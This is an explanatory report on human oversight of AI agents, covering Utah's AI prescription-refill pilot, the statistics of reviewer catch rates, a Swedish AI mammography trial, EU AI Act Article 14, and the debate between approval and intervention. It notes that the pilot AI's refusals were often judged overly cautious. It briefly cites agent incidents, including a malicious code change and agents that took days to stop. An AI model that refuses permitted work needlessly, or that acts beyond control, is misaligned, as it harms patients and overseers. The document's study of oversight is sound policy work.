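### Why an update restarts the count

The bound applies only to the system that handled the cases and to patients like those in the cases. A new version of the model may fix an old fault and introduce a new one, so its count starts at zero. The company can rerun old cases through the new version and have physicians examine every changed answer. This precaution is sensible and takes little work, but it doesn't test the new version on situations that the old cases didn't include.

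Even a small change to Doctronic's AI could make its past record a less complete guide to its performance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and declined to in the other 28%. Physicians considered 31% of those refusals overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. The AI would then be approving patients whom it used to hand to a doctor. Even a perfect record on earlier approvals wouldn't show how well it judges these patients, because those approvals would include no patients like them.

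A change of patients or drugs has the same effect. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to extend the program to patients as young as 13, but a clean record with adults is limited evidence about teenagers. Utah has already tightened its rules for Doctronic for a similar reason. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 for each group of medications. Under the old rule, 240 might have been for blood pressure and only 10 for depression, and 10 prescriptions without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

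Nolla's agreement requires all parties to sign any change to the protocol. This protects patients from an unannounced model update only if the parties treat a new model as a change to the protocol. Coding agents pose the same problem more often, because developers replace the underlying models every few months. A team that stopped reviewing certain code changes because the agent did well in the spring may be relying on a different model by the fall.

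If a side effect takes two months to appear, a patient who started treatment last week can't yet be counted as free of it. Stage 1 can end after four weeks, so it is better at catching prescriptions that look wrong to a physician than those that turn out badly later.

### Reviewers who miss errors or disagree

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share *c*, a clean record limits only the rate of errors they would notice, and the upper bound on the rate of all serious errors rises to 3/(*c* × *n*). At a catch rate of 50%, 100 clean cases are consistent with an error rate of up to 6%, and 500 with up to 1.2%. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 100 clean cases would be consistent with up to 22%. Physicians probably take prescriptions more seriously than those testers took a simulated command, but nobody has published a catch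 rate for physicians.

Nolla's two physician reviewers in stage 1 should help. If each independently caught half of the errors, together they would catch 75%, and the bound after 100 cases would be 4%. But both see the same photographs and questionnaire, so they may miss the same errors. If a patient wrongly answers that she isn't pregnant, the second physician is no more likely to notice than the first.

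Physicians also disagree with one another, so agreement with them is an uncertain measure of safety. In Doctronic's pilot, the first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals. When that physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Doctronic would have missed Nolla's 95% threshold if only the first physician's approvals counted, but met it if either physician's did.

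The second count could not have been lower than the first, because the second physician reviewed only the first one's objections. A fairer method would also send a random sample of approved renewals to a second physician. The first-phase data also came from Doctronic's own physicians, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

The 10% sample in stage 3 has another limit. Even with perfect reviewers, it would find only about one error in ten, and only after the prescription had gone out. Its main use is to show whether the AI has become worse. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians read 100 of them. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the sample will almost certainly include an error, but at a rate of 0.2% it will include one in only about one month out of five. If Nolla issues only 50 prescriptions a month, physicians will read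 just 5 and would usually miss even the jump to 5%. A minimum number of cases would therefore be a better rule for a small pilot than a minimum percentage.

Doctors' groups have objected to how the state supervises these pilots. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, which the board had learned about only after it went live. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This was a reasonable answer for the first phase but doesn't address what happens when that review ends. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

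### Matching human review to risk

Reviewers who check a random sample spend most of their time on easy cases. An institution can instead have a program rate the risk of each case and have reviewers spend more time on the riskiest, as Anthropic's Claude Code team does with pull requests. The best evidence for this approach comes from breast cancer screening, where the AI scores images but takes no action on its own, so it isn't an agent.

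Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In a randomized trial of about 106,000 women, half received this standard reading. For the other half, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| Measure | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
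|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | Baseline | 12% fewer (not statistically significant) |
| Reading workload (interim results) | Baseline | 44% less |

False alarms did not increase. The reduction in work is about what one would expect from the design. If two people read every mammogram, 100 mammograms require 200 readings. If 90 need one reader and 10 need two, the total is 110 readings, or 45% fewer.

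The women were randomly assigned to a kind of reading, so the comparison is much stronger than Anthropic's figures on flagged sessions or reverted code. It is good evidence that an institution can reduce human review while getting better results. The improvement may have come partly from concentrating radiologists on risky images and partly from showing them where to look, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Some of the additional cancers found might never have caused harm, which is one reason the cancers diagnosed between screenings matter.

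The trial doesn't support leaving low-risk cases unread, because at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Utah's third stage goes further and leaves up to 90% of prescriptions unread. The trial also benefited from a risk score for a single, well-studied disease. A program that rates the risk of code changes or office emails has to anticipate many kinds of harm. If it scored a dangerous case as safe, that case would get less attention than under random sampling. Institutions can protect themselves by reviewing the high-risk cases and a small random sample of the rest. The sample also lets them estimate what the risk score misses.

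### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit decisions and parts of policing, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The requirement does not cover most coding agents, but it would probably cover an agent like Mona, which screened and interviewed baristas for the café in Stockholm, because that work is part of hiring.

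Providers, the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, and ignore or reverse it
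- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

A separate article requires organizations that use the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement would help in cases like England's 2020 exam grades, where the outside advisers had no power to change anything.

Article 14 requires a person to approve each action only in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police database. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. As in the first stage of Utah's pilot, the law requires two people where a mistake could be serious and a single reviewer might simply agree with the machine.

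These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies should check which timetable is in force before planning around any of these dates.

The article's main weakness is that it doesn't say what minimum share of errors overseers must catch. A provider can tell users about automation bias and supply a stop button without knowing how often users would notice an error. The word "effectively" gives regulators some room to object, but they would need evidence of how well the overseers perform. Utah's benchmarks are cruder, but they commit the company to numbers.

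### Guidance on agents that leave the building

Rules written for one system and one overseer fit less well when agents from different organizations deal with each other. Reid and colleagues divide such deployments into three tiers by who can control them. In the simplest, one organization runs all the agents and can change or stop any of them. In the next, several organizations share a platform and a set of rules. In the last, agents meet on the open internet, where no one is in charge.

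An organization's power to intervene shrinks from one tier to the next. A company can halt its own purchasing agent, but if a supplier's agent keeps sending false invoices, it can only block them or complain. Similarly, in July Hugging Face could lock out OpenAI's agents but couldn't switch them off. Reid and colleagues advise organizations to identify which tier an agent operates in before choosing controls, and to recognize the limits of their own control.

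Reid and colleagues also warn that oversight can saturate, meaning that events arrive faster than people can respond. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which finds that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. Reid and colleagues don't recommend policy, so they don't settle which actions should need a person's approval.

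### Approval or the ability to intervene

People who favor mandatory approval want a person to agree before an agent does anything consequential, such as moving money, deleting records or prescribing a drug. They argue mainly that checking afterward is too late when an action can't be undone. Approval also makes it clear who made the decision. The American College of Physicians is defending a similar principle for medicine when it asks Utah to preserve physician oversight.

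Anthropic argues that it is too early for regulators to prescribe a particular form of oversight, and that they should ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and step in when it matters. That requires products that clearly show users what the agent is doing and give them a simple way to redirect it, and models that recognize when they are unsure and ask. Anthropic also wants companies to monitor how people use agents after release, because pre-release tests can't show how oversight works in practice. The company sells agents and benefits when they run with fewer interruptions, but its argument has to be judged on the evidence.

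Some of that evidence counts strongly against relying on approval. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even early in a session. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the questionable actions were no stricter than people who saw everything. A law that requires approval can't easily make people think before they click. People do better when they understand the request and expect trouble. They reject far more plans than permission prompts, and the open-source maintainer refused the malicious change from AISI's agent.

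Relying on intervention also has problems. A person can intervene only after noticing something, and some actions finish in less than a second. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and it took days to stop the agents in the Hugging Face and AISI incidents.

Anthropic's case also draws mainly on software development. The company acknowledges that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Users in those fields may be slower to trust agents or may supervise them differently. So the habits of experienced programmers are weak evidence about how a hospital or a bank should oversee an agent.

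The two positions overlap. Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action, but it advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. A rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would cause much less friction. Those actions made up 0.8% of Anthropic's sample, and at that rate a person would see about one prompt for every 125 tool calls.

Such a rule would still depend on someone identifying the irreversible actions correctly. This is fairly easy for payments, prescriptions and emails to customers, because the type of action is enough to tell. It is much harder for a command that runs a script, since the script might delete a database. A regulator could therefore require approval for a short list of clearly defined actions. For everything else, it could ask companies to show how often their monitoring catches planted errors and how quickly it stops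 them.
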